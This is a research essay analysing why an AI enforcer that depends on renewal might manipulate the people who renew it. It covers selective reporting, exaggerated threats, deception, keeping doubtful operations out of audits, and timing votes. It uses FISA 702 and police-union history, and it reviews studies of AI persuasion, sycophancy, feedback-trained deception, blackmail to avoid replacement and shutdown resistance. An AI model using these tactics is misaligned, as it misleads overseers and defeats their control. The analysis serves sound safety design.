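A diagram cannot show how strong an incentive is, or whether a system will act on it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) notes that a system may fail to pursue an incentive because it had too little data or training. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) adds that an incentive has no effect unless it enters the agent's own decision problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly distinguishes a system's ability to undermine human control from its propensity to use that ability. These are reasons to doubt that today's systems would act on the incentive. They are weaker reasons for a superintelligence that plans years ahead, because Carroll and colleagues expect the incentive to matter more when a system can influence people with little effort and has a long time to do it.

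### From good work to deception

Not all influence is manipulation, and people disagree about where manipulation begins. Carroll and colleagues find four marks that definitions use in different combinations:

- Incentive: the system's training rewards it for changing people's beliefs or behaviour.
- Intent: the system acts as if it had planned the change. If holders stopped reading its threat bulletins, an enforcer that wrote them to help hospitals would carry on, while one that wrote them to win votes would stop or rewrite them.
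- Covertness: people do not know how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: the change leaves people worse off than they would otherwise have been.

Harm is the hardest to judge because somebody has to decide what the holders would have believed without the enforcer's influence. If they had heard nothing from the enforcer, they would be ignorant, so the opinions they would have held are a poor standard. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that a program that teaches mathematics would be useless if it never changed what students believed.

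They use covertness to distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. People who are persuaded or coerced know about the influence, but only those who are persuaded accept it. Coercion means leaving a person only one acceptable choice. An enforcer that has prevented all rival systems could coerce the holders openly, by truthfully telling them that they would soon be at war without it.

An enforcer seeking renewal could do any of the following, which run roughly from the least objectionable to the most:

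| Conduct | Example | Effect on the holders |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the job well | It stops an outbreak and people notice | They get the protection they wanted |
| Reporting truthfully | It publishes every raid, including the mistaken ones | They can judge its work |
| Choosing which successes to publish | It announces ten good raids and leaves out two bad ones | They hear only true statements but think too well of it |
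| Exaggerating threats | It describes a remote risk as imminent | They give up money or freedom for little benefit |
| Letting a threat grow | It waits a week to close a laboratory so that the public sees the danger | They run a real risk without knowing why |
| Favouring friendly politicians | It gives one candidate damaging facts about another | They may lose their seats to its supporters |
| Deceiving | It invents evidence of a virus or hides its own overreach | They cannot tell whether it is doing any of the rest |

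The order is open to argument. Letting a threat grow could kill thousands of people, which is surely worse than many lies. An enforcer that knowingly exaggerates is also deceiving people, because it intends them to believe something it thinks is false. Lies about evidence and overreach belong at the bottom because holders who are fooled about those can't use any of their other powers sensibly.

The cases in the middle of the table cause the most trouble in practice, because an enforcer can mislead without making a false statement. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to keep a friend from flying by talking about real recent crashes. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* shows that this kind of selection works even on a perfectly rational audience. In its example, a prosecutor must report the results of his investigation honestly but can choose what kind of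 investigation to run.

Their arithmetic carries over to an enforcer. Suppose the holders think there is a 30 per cent chance that the danger still justifies having one, and will renew its mandate if that chance reaches 50 per cent. A study that settled the question would lead to renewal 30 per cent of the time. The enforcer instead designs a study that always raises the alarm when the danger is real, and also raises it in three sevenths of the cases when it isn't. The chance of an alarm is

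0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6,

and the chance that the danger is real, given an alarm, is 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or exactly 50 per cent. The holders therefore renew 60 per cent of the time, twice as often as they would after a conclusive study, and half of those renewals are mistakes. The enforcer has reported every result truthfully, and the holders knew exactly how the study worked. They would have done better to choose the study themselves.

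Little (2023) reviews models of this kind and defines persuasion as any attempt to make someone's beliefs or behaviour more favourable to the persuader. The review considers only fully rational targets. Real delegates are tired, busy and sometimes frightened, so they are probably easier to sway.

A commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* worries that a superintelligence under American or Chinese control could disrupt the other country's culture with propaganda. The commenter thinks the night watchman could prevent this, but legitimate influence is hard to tell from illegitimate influence. An enforcer given this job would also have to decide whether a campaign against its own renewal counted as propaganda.

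### Dividing effort between work and persuasion

Companies have the same problem with their employees. Milgrom and Roberts (1990) describe "influence costs", which include the time that employees spend trying to sway their managers and the bad decisions that follow. For example, someone hoping for promotion may spend working time polishing their credentials. These costs arise even when managers are honest and intelligent. If managers refused to listen, they would lose useful information, because the people affected by a decision often know most about it. In *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, Milgrom (1988) proposes limiting managers' discretion over decisions that matter a great deal to employees but little to the organisation. The decision to renew an enforcer matters a great deal to everybody, so the people who make it cannot give up their discretion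 so easily.

A small model shows when an enforcer would neglect its work to campaign. Let w be the share of its effort that goes into work and 1 − w the share that goes into persuasion. A full term's work is worth 1, and renewal is worth F. The chance of renewal is a + bw + d(1 − w), where a is the chance that it would have anyway, b is how much a full term's work adds and d is how much a full term's persuasion adds. The enforcer's payoff is

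w + F(a + bw + d(1 − w)).

If it moves all its effort from work to persuasion, it loses 1 and raises the chance of renewal by d − b, which is worth F(d − b). Persuasion therefore pays when

F(d − b) > 1.

If a = 0.6, b = 0.2 and d = 0.3, an enforcer that only does its work has an 80 per cent chance of renewal, compared with 90 per cent for one that only persuades.

| Value of renewal (F) | Payoff from work alone | Payoff from persuasion alone |
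|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 + 5 × 0.8 = 5 | 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 |
| 10 | 1 + 10 × 0.8 = 9 | 10 × 0.9 = 9 |
| 20 | 1 + 20 × 0.8 = 17 | 20 × 0.9 = 18 |

The enforcer with F = 20 persuades instead of working, yet the holders renew it more often than the one with F = 5, which works, so a long run of renewals is weak evidence that an enforcer has served them well. If work raised the chance of renewal more than persuasion did, an enforcer would never do better by persuading, however large F became. Founders can therefore try to lower F and d or raise b.

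For an enforcer that values only its work, F depends on how much work renewal lets it do. Suppose its grant lasts one year, every year's work is worth 1 and it always works. With an 80 per cent chance of renewal each time, it can expect 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 years of work after a renewal, so F = 5 and it has no reason to campaign. The same is true with other numbers, as long as every year matters equally and renewal is never certain, because spending a whole year campaigning would only postpone the same work, with some risk of never doing it.

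The result changes when later years matter more. Suppose this year is quiet, but equipment for making viruses is about to become cheap, and each later year's work will be worth 4. Then F is 4 × 5 = 20, and the enforcer does best to spend the quiet year campaigning so that it will still be operating in the dangerous years. A loyal enforcer would therefore be most tempted to campaign in quiet years, when holders also have the most reason to ask whether they still need it.

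An enforcer or sponsor that enjoyed power for its own sake would have a higher F in every year. Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge*, study elected officials who want both to do what they think right and to stay in office. Suppose that an official believes the unpopular choice is right, and that voters will not find out whether it was before the next election. In the notation of Maskin's lectures, she gains G from doing what she thinks right, R from the perks of another term, and discounts the next term by a factor β. If she makes the unpopular choice, she gets G now and loses her office. If she makes the popular one, she keeps her office and gets β(G + R) later. She panders to the voters when

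β(G + R) > G.

With β = 0.9 and perks worth half of G, the left side is 1.35G, so she panders. With no perks it is 0.9G, so she does what she thinks right. Pandering means fitting the work to public opinion rather than trying to change that opinion. An enforcer that pandered might spare a dangerous laboratory because the country running it was popular with the delegates. Indifference to power also protects against this, unless the next term matters much more than the present one.

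Both models make persuasion look rarer than it would be. In the first, the enforcer either works or persuades all the time, because each extra hour of persuasion does as much as the one before. In reality the first press conference probably does more than the hundredth. If persuasion adds d√(1 − w) to the chance of renewal, the best share of effort to spend on it is

(Fd ÷ (2 + 2Fb))².

This comes to 14 per cent when F is 5 and 36 per cent when F is 20, so even the enforcer that had no reason to give up a year's work now campaigns a little. A superintelligence might need only a tiny part of its computing power to write a personal briefing for every delegate. Persuasion would then take almost nothing away from its work and would be worthwhile at nearly any value of F, unless the holders punished it.

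### Committees, operators and the public

How much an enforcer can achieve by persuasion depends on whom it has to persuade. Usually a committee controls its funding, thousands of operators carry out its decisions, and delegates renew its mandate, or the public does if the founders put renewal to a popular vote.

| Audience | What the enforcer needs from it | Most tempting conduct | What might expose it |
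|---|---|---|---|
| Budget committee | A few votes, once a year | Selective reports and favours for particular members | Auditors, rival members and their staff |
| Operators | Most of the workforce, at every order | One-sided briefings and a say in who gets hired | What operators see for themselves |
| Public | Millions of votes, every few years | Frightening stories and help for friendly politicians | Journalists and opposing campaigns |

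An enforcer has the fewest people to win over when it depends on a committee. If six of the fifteen members support it, six oppose it and three are undecided, it needs only two more votes. It can study those three closely and find out what each wants. Committee members may be experts with good staff, but they still rely on the enforcer for much of what they know. Milgrom and Roberts describe the same difficulty in the US Congress, which relies on the armed forces to tell it what they need. Congress knows they have reasons to slant the answer, but it can't separate officers' ambitions and rivalry between the services from real concern for national security, so it still doesn't know how much to spend.

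Operators are harder to win over secretly, because there are thousands of them and any one can talk to a journalist. They can also check some claims directly. But the enforcer has to brief them before every operation, so it has a legitimate channel to all of them and plenty of practice using it. It might not need to change their minds if it can influence who gets the job, for instance by recommending agreeable recruits and finding fault with sceptics.

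Members of the public have less reason than either group to examine what the enforcer tells them. As Maskin and Tirole note, one citizen's vote almost never changes the result, so each is tempted to leave studying the question to others. A frightening story can therefore persuade many of them. But a campaign that reaches millions of people is hard to hide, and opponents can answer it. That protection would weaken if the enforcer could privately tell each voter a different story.

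People may also become fond of an enforcer that talks to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users form increasingly strong emotional attachments to AI systems and that some may seek to remove restrictions on these systems for ethical reasons, though it considers the prevalence of such motives very uncertain. If enough voters came to see an expiry date as cruel to the enforcer, they might vote to abolish the date.

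The audiences also affect one another. A committee member who privately doubts the enforcer may still vote for its budget if frightened constituents demand it. An enforcer that depends on a committee may therefore find it easier to influence the public than the committee itself, especially if the committee has strict rules about private contact.

### Independence as an alternative

If dependence gives an enforcer a reason to shape opinion, its founders might prefer to make it independent. In Maskin and Tirole's model, officials who never face re-election ("judges") have no reason to pander. When politicians are desperate to keep office, voters do better leaving the decision to judges or making it themselves. But voters cannot remove a judge whose goals turn out to differ from theirs. If an ASI held that position, one bad appointment could last indefinitely.

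An independent enforcer also has less reason to respond to people's complaints. Besides control incentives, Everitt and colleagues define "response incentives", which an agent has on a variable if every optimal policy would change the agent's decision when that variable changed. Designers may want an AI to have a response incentive on its off switch, so that it shuts down when somebody presses the switch. Suppose hospital staff complain that an enforcer's inspections interrupt surgery. If their governments vote on its renewal, the enforcer has reason to find out about the complaint and change the timetable. An independent enforcer would do so only if the complaint was relevant to its mandate or the mandate told it to respect such complaints, so people would be relying entirely on the mandate.

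Even a formally independent enforcer can have reason to please those who have something to offer it. India's Supreme Court judges do not need the government's approval to stay on the bench, but the government can give them prestigious jobs after they retire. In *Jobs for Justice(s)*, Aney, Dam and Ko (2017) examined the court's cases involving the government from 1999 to 2014 and found that the hope of such jobs led judges to rule in the government's favour. An AI enforcer with a permanent mandate might still want permission to expand its duties or build a more capable successor, and would then have reason to seek the favour of whoever could grant it.

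Even the nightwatchman that Forethought would put on every space probe could influence its own rules by shaping people's opinions, because a universal vote can change those rules. If it cares about preventing the disasters that the rules are meant to prevent, it gains from persuading people not to relax them. It would lack that motive if it cared only about enforcing the current rules, whatever they were, and its makers would have to get that distinction exactly right.

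## Evidence from human agencies and from AI systems

Police forces, prison services and spy agencies need politicians to renew their powers and budgets, and have long tried to influence those politicians. Their record gives some idea of how an AI enforcer might treat its holders, but the comparison is imperfect. Officials want careers and pensions, which an AI system may not, and they take weeks to prepare a campaign that an AI system could write in minutes. Experiments on AI models cover other parts of the question, such as how well models persuade people and what they learn when training rewards approval.

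### A surveillance power with an expiry date

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let American intelligence agencies collect the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad from US phone and internet companies, without a court order for each person. Congress passed it in 2008 with an end date, so the agencies had to keep asking Congress to renew it. They had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on anoni.net.

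When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect the American's messages too, and the FBI can then search those messages by the American's name without a warrant. Many critics accept the spying on foreigners but object to these searches. For almost two decades, legislators from both parties have tried to require court approval for them. The House of Representatives voted in 2014 and 2015 to deny money for warrantless searches, but neither measure became law. In April 2024, a proposal to require a warrant failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie.

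Leaving aside short extensions, Congress renewed the law three times before 2026:

| Year | House vote | Senate vote | Length of renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 301–118 | 73–23 | Five years |
| 2018 | 256–164 | 65–34 | Six years |
| 2024 | 273–147 | 60–34 | Two years |
| 2026 | 235–191 | 47–52, on whether to take up the House's bill | Three years proposed, none granted |

Senate support fell with each vote, although officials had gained years of practice at asking for it. An agency does not necessarily become more persuasive with experience, at least when its failures become public between votes.

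### What the agencies disclosed and withheld

In 2012 senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall asked how many people in the United States had been affected by the programme. The inspector general for the intelligence agencies replied that producing an estimate was beyond his office's capacity and would itself violate Americans' privacy. Congress renewed the law that December without an estimate. In 2017, with another renewal approaching, Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, also told senators that an estimate was infeasible. The explanation has some merit, since analysts might have to investigate many strangers to find out which were American, but Congress voted twice without knowing how many Americans the power affected.

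In April 2022 the court that supervises the programme counted more than 278,000 improper FBI searches, including searches for 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign, according to Locke Step in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*. The public could not read the court's opinion until a year later. Locke Step is a pseudonymous blogger who favours a warrant requirement.

By its own count, the FBI then searched for Americans much less often. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain* reports 119,383 searches in 2022, 57,094 in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, attributes the drop to the law's 2024 renewal, which came with 56 changes. But more than half of the drop came before the renewal passed, and many of the changes only put into law what the FBI's director had already ordered.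 The approaching vote may have encouraged him to order them, which would be an example of dependence improving an agency's conduct, but the court's criticism alone may have been enough.

The count left out searches made with a filter in one FBI system. The filter let staff pick a participant in a conversation and read that person's messages, and the FBI did not log this as a search. The Justice Department became concerned about the filter around August 2024, a few months after Congress renewed the law. Gerstell argues that most of these searches would probably have complied with the rules, but he admits that nobody has the data to show it. In 2026 the court reportedly ruled that the agencies must count such searches, and the Trump administration planned to appeal.

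Kash Patel, the FBI's director, has told Congress that the bureau's searches are more than 99 per cent compliant. *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a commentary in Homeland Security Newswire, accuses the government of covering up misuse, on the grounds that auditors could not see searches that nobody logged. The public evidence cannot establish that the government intended to hide misuse. But even an honest figure of 99 per cent would cover only the searches that staff had logged. An AI enforcer could similarly report a nearly perfect record by leaving its most doubtful operations out of the category that its holders audit.

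Two senators, one from each party, asked the government in April 2026 to publish the court's order within fifteen days. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reports that the order was still unpublished on 4 December.

The agencies were also slow to publish the law's successes. Legislators complained for months that the administration had said too little in the law's defence. Shortly before the April deadline, it released new examples, including a foiled attack on a Taylor Swift concert in 2024. George Barnes, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency, told CyberScoop that such examples frustrated him because they teach adversaries what the agency can do. When an agency has good reasons to keep most of its work secret, it is hard to tell whether it has released only the parts that help its case.

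McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, reported the government's favourite statistic, that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702. This is evidence of heavy use, but it does not show how much the agencies would have learned by other means, or whether they need to search without a warrant for information about Americans.

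### The renewal that failed

In April 2026 President Trump wanted FISA renewed for 18 months with no changes. He appealed to Republicans on social media, and the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, spoke to Republican legislators directly, according to Newsmax's *Senate Passes Short-Term FISA Renewal After Longer Renewal Collapsed in House* (2026). Officials argued that a warrant requirement would slow urgent investigations. The House still rejected a five-year deal, and 20 Republicans then helped block the 18-month version, according to Kim's *House approves short-term extension of key surveillance law* (2026). Congress extended the law until 30 April.

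The House then passed a three-year renewal that would have required FBI lawyers to approve searches for Americans and allowed prison sentences of up to five years for anyone who deliberately misused the system. To win over reluctant Republicans, House leaders attached a ban on a digital currency, which the central bank had not created. The Senate Republican leader had repeatedly said he would not accept the ban, according to KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026). Congress instead extended the program by another 45 days, as KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) reports.

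By June the argument was about Bill Pulte, a housing regulator whom Trump had made acting director of national intelligence. House Democrats refused to support any extension unless Trump withdrew him. The House rejected a final three-week extension by 198 to 218, and the law lapsed on 12 June. States Newsroom's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* (2026) describes the lapse as the first missed deadline in nearly two decades, although The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the Senate narrowly missed the midnight deadline in 2024 before voting to renew.

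The vote therefore revealed little about what Congress thought of the surveillance itself. A digital currency and one man's appointment probably did as much to end the law as the 278,000 improper searches. But the vote does show that legislators can refuse an enforcement agency's request even when the president, the CIA and the majority party's leaders all press them to agree.

Collection did not stop on 12 June, although supporters of renewal had warned that it would "go dark" that day. In March the court had approved the programme for a year, and the law lets each approval run to its end even if the law has lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that companies must still obey existing orders and that the court can punish them if they refuse. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group that wants a warrant requirement, accused supporters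 of renewal of using the "go dark" warning to make members of Congress accept a bill without reforms.

The Brennan Center calculates that this allows collection until 17 March 2027, about nine months after the lapse. Jay Clayton, who became director of national intelligence, later testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. He still wanted a quick renewal because he feared companies might stop cooperating.

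The long overlap protected the public from a sudden gap, but it also weakened the refusal. If an AI enforcer could obtain a year's operating permit a few weeks before its mandate expired, its holders' refusal would have no effect for most of a year, and the enforcer could use that time to ask again.

In November Clayton, Ratcliffe and the US attorney general again urged Congress to renew the law before newly elected members took their seats in January. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) reports that the incoming Democratic majority would probably have demanded stronger warrant rules. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, thought a renewal could pass in 2026 only as part of a larger bill. Civil society groups objected to adding it to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes, because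 members would get no separate vote on a warrant requirement. Negotiators had not settled the matter by 18 November.

An enforcer that cannot persuade the people who currently hold power over it can thus try to choose when they vote, or tie its request to other measures that they would have to reject along with it. Neither tactic involves lying. Using them also does not prove that the officials acted in bad faith, because people who sincerely believed that a lapse endangered lives would do the same.

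### Officers who campaign

Enforcement officers also try to influence who gets elected. The Fraternal Order of Police, a large American police union and social club, endorsed Donald Trump for president in 2016. Four years earlier it had declined to endorse Mitt Romney, a Republican who opposed public-sector unions. In *Blue Endorsements Matter* (2019), Michael Zoorob found that places with more of the organisation's lodges per person swung further toward the Republican candidate between the two elections. Surveys also indicated that police officers were more politically active in 2016.

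The comparison controls for any difference between places that stayed the same over the four years. It cannot rule out that towns with many lodges favoured Trump for some other reason that was absent from Romney's campaign. The finding also concerns an organisation whose members live in thousands of communities and can talk to neighbours who already know them. An AI enforcer would have no such members unless its human operators campaigned for it.

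California's prison officers helped shape the demand for their own work, a history Joshua Page tells in *The Toughest Beat* (2011). Their union, the California Correctional Peace Officers Association, became one of the state's most powerful political donors while the prison population grew from about 25,000 in 1980 to more than 160,000 in 2000. In 1994 the union gave roughly $100,000 to the campaign for the "Three Strikes" law, under which someone with two serious or violent convictions could get 25 years to life for any further felony.

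The union also helped found and fund organisations of crime victims. A bereaved parent asking for longer sentences could be more persuasive to voters than a prison officer with a job to protect. An AI enforcer might find similar allies among survivors of an outbreak. Their grief and opinions would be genuine, but the public might hear much less from people whose laboratories the enforcer had closed by mistake.

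Three Strikes would almost certainly have passed in 1994 without the union's money. About 72 per cent of voters supported it, after a man with a long criminal record murdered a twelve-year-old girl. The growth of the prisons also helped create the union's power by giving it more members and dues.

The union's later campaigns against reform may have mattered more. In 2004 it joined the governor and wealthy donors in opposing a measure to soften Three Strikes. The measure had led in the polls until shortly before the election, but it lost with 47 per cent of the vote. In 2008 the union spent more than a million dollars opposing a measure to send more drug offenders to treatment, and that measure also lost. The union did not campaign against a narrower reform of Three Strikes in 2012, and 69 per cent of voters approved it. These results suggest that the union's opposition had some effect, but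 by 2012 crime had fallen and the state was struggling to pay for its prisons, which may also explain that year's vote.

### Independence through good work

Some agencies have won over politicians by being useful. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), Daniel Carpenter studied three American departments between 1862 and 1928. The Post Office and the Department of Agriculture gained freedom to start their own programmes, and Congress often deferred to them even when many members preferred something else. The Department of the Interior had comparable legal powers but never gained the same freedom.

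Carpenter attributes the difference mainly to reputation. Postal officials showed that they could sort mail on moving trains and deliver it to remote farms, so farmers, merchants and reformers supported them when they proposed to carry parcels and run savings banks. At the Department of Agriculture, Gifford Pinchot built a corps of trained foresters, and in 1905 Congress transferred the national forests from the Interior Department to his control. These agencies had support from many groups with little else in common, which made it politically risky to oppose them and hard for any one group to control them.

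This is evidence that b, the amount by which good work raises the chance of renewal in the earlier model of effort, can be large. That is encouraging for people who want an enforcer's work to count for more than its campaigning. The history of Section 702 also fits, since much of the opposition to renewing it came from legislators who no longer trusted the FBI after its improper searches.

However, the officials in Carpenter's agencies not only did good work but also put great effort into publicizing it to shape opinion. Pinchot was a tireless publicist. Harvey Wiley, the Department of Agriculture's chief chemist, fed preservatives to young volunteers whom newspapers called the "poison squad". He then used the publicity and his friendships with women's clubs to campaign for the food and drug law of 1906.

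An AI enforcer would find it harder to earn a reputation this way. A farmer knew whether the mail had arrived, but the public could not tell whether a year passed without a pandemic because the enforcer had prevented one or because there was none to prevent. They would have to rely on the enforcer's account of what might have happened.

A deserved reputation also weakens the check. Politicians came to defer to the successful agencies Carpenter studied. If the same happened with an AI enforcer, holders would renew its mandate without looking closely. They might be right to do so for many years, but they would be slower to notice if its behaviour changed.

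### How well AI persuades

Human agencies can persuade only as well as their staff can. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with people who persuade others for a living or for sport. In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, the models and the human experts tried to persuade 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations.

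In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a human or an AI, usually for about fourteen minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them which it was. A control group talked to a chatbot about a non-political topic. The human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters, who included four world champions, chose the proposals and prepared in advance.

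| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | Points by which AI beat them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had spent eight hours studying what the AI would have written at each point in their earlier conversations. This narrowed the gap in persuasiveness but did not close it, and none of the 275 people in the first two experiments was reliably more persuasive than the AI.

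The models' advantage seems to have come from supplying more information. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. This seriously weakens the hope that holders will see through a misleading enforcer. Delegates would know more than the average participant, but knowledge gave only modest protection. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among less-informed ones.

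In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. So the effect extended to giving away real money, though the amounts were small.

When the researchers questioned participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

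An enforcer that must win a vote every two years would therefore gain little from one conversation long before the vote. But it could talk to every delegate the week before, and again the following week if the vote was late. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations make the effect last or grow. Their participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers. The results may not carry over to delegates who expect the enforcer to argue for itself and hear from its opponents on the same day.

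The models in these experiments had instructions to persuade, so the results measure an ability and not an inclination to use it.

### What models learn from approval

Training can teach a model to seek approval by bad means without anyone telling it to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues showed this by training small language models, now long outdated, to earn good ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a booking model learned to report failed bookings as successful because users rated the false reports more highly.

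The most worrying result was that even when only 2 per cent of users were open to manipulation, models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating the rest properly. An inspector who sampled conversations at random would mostly have seen good behaviour. The equivalent for an enforcer that had to satisfy fifteen delegates would be to brief fourteen honestly and one dishonestly. Adding safety training or filtering out bad examples with another model helped in some settings, but in others it made the manipulation subtler.

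The users were played by AI models, so real people might have noticed more. But a milder version of the problem soon reached the public. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter users and endorse their mistakes. The company explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, which had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. Some of its testers had felt that the model seemed slightly off, but users in trials appeared to like it, and OpenAI released it.

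*Moloch's Bargain* (2025), by Batu El and James Zou, describes a situation closer to an enforcer's, in which models were trained to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the election task, models gained 4.9 per cent in vote share, but their speeches contained 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populist rhetoric, even though their instructions told them to stay truthful. The voters were simulated and the models were small, but these results should still make a founder hesitate to use renewal votes as a training reward.

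People may encourage an AI to flatter them. Myra Cheng and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that participants rated flattering answers higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. If holders gave an enforcer good marks for pleasant briefings, they would be training it to write more of them.

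### An enforcer that agrees with its inspectors

An AI's tendency to please users also makes it harder to check by questioning. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) asked six models whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. After each answer, a simulated user either asked if the model was sure or said the answer was wrong.

Just asking the question changed 4 to 11 per cent of answers, and contradicting the model changed 15 to 34 per cent. On average, contradiction made models abandon a correct answer in 19.4 per cent of all trials and correct a wrong one in only 6.1 per cent. Models designed to reason at length before answering did not resist much better. Jittham concludes that human oversight may increase an AI's deference instead of catching its errors.

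The evidence for this is weak. Jittham worked alone, used older models and tested one task. The models' first answers were right only about 60 per cent of the time, and a model that is wrong that often has some reason to reconsider when a person disagrees. The published figures also conflict. The changes in answers imply that accuracy fell by about 13 points, but Jittham reports a fall of 6.3.

If an enforcer did behave this way, though, its inspectors would learn very little by challenging it. Suppose 90 per cent of its findings are right, and when an inspector objects, it withdraws 40 per cent of the wrong ones and 20 per cent of the right ones. If inspectors object to 100 findings, it withdraws 4 wrong ones and 18 right ones, so more than four fifths of the withdrawn findings were correct. The inspectors may think the check is working well while dangerous laboratories stay open.

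People also defer to machines, as participants did in Holbrook and colleagues' simulated drone missions. If the enforcer and its inspector each tend to defer to the other, their agreement is poor evidence that either is right.

### When a model faces replacement

Several experiments have tested what models do when people plan to replace them or turn them off. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with the AI company Anthropic, placed sixteen models from several developers in fictional companies. In some versions a model learned that the company would replace it, and in others that its goals conflicted with the company's. Models from every developer sometimes did serious harm, such as blackmailing the person responsible for replacing them, to avoid replacement or pursue their goals. They did this less often when told not to, but they did not stop.

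These results bear directly on dependence, because blackmailing an official is a crude way to keep that official's support. However, Lynch and colleagues designed their scenarios to leave the models few other options, and said they had seen no such behaviour in real use. An enforcer approaching a renewal vote would have many easier options, from doing its job well to writing a flattering report, and we cannot predict from the experiments which it would choose.

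A second group of tests shows how much can depend on the wording of instructions. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research reported in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) that some models interfered with a shutdown to finish their work. Some did so up to 97 per cent of the time even when explicitly told not to. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind made it clear to the models that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task, and the resistance disappeared in their tests. They concluded that the models had probably been confused about what people wanted, not trying to survive.

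That explanation is reassuring about those models, but it matters less to the people an enforcer might resist. A system that keeps working because it thinks its task comes first can do as much damage as one that wants to survive. An enforcer told both to prevent pandemics and to accept the end of its mandate would face the same conflict unless its founders had stated which instruction came first.

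## Designing a dependency that is hard to capture

In the earlier model of effort, persuasion is worthwhile when F(d − b) exceeds 1, where F is the value of renewal, d is how much persuasion raises the chance of renewal, and b is how much work raises it. Founders can lower F, lower d or raise b in several ways. They can also arrange the holders so that it is hard for anyone to win them all over at once. That matters most against a human sponsor, because engineers can train an enforcer's goals but not a sponsor's.

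### Ending tasks and successors

An enforcer has little to gain from renewal once its job is finished. The Sheriff that shuts down after catching a rogue program works this way, and founders could apply the same principle to a continuing duty by dividing it into jobs that end. They might commission an enforcer to inspect 200 named laboratories by June, then decide separately whether to order another round. However, nobody would be watching for new dangers between rounds, and an enforcer that valued the work could prolong it. The design would be failing if jobs regularly overran or if the enforcer regularly finished one by reporting an urgent need for another.

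Some researchers would go further and give an AI the goal of shutting down. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) argues that such a system would press its own off button if it could, so the founders of an enforcer would have to keep the button out of reach until the work was done. An enforcer with this goal might then manipulate people into shutting it down, perhaps by behaving alarmingly, though the paper argues that this danger is not so serious. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) points out that an AI with the goal of shutting itself down might find a disastrous way to do it, while one with the goal of pressing the button might press it and keep running. It suggests giving the AI the goal of shutting down by pressing the button.

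For a duty that never ends, founders can prepare a successor with the same mandate. The speech that raised the chance of renewal by ten percentage points would prevent an expected 0.8 outbreaks, because the enforcer would prevent all of the next ten and the world without it would prevent only two. If a successor would prevent nine, the same speech would prevent only 0.1 × (10 − 9) = 0.1 expected outbreaks.

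The model of effort gives a similar result. With F = 20, b = 0.2 and d = 0.3, a loyal enforcer did best to campaign. If a successor would do a share s of the work that the enforcer hopes to do after renewal, F falls to 20(1 − s), and campaigning pays only if

20(1 − s) × 0.1 > 1,

which means s < 0.5. A successor only a little more than half as good is therefore enough to keep this enforcer at work, although it might still campaign a little in its spare time.

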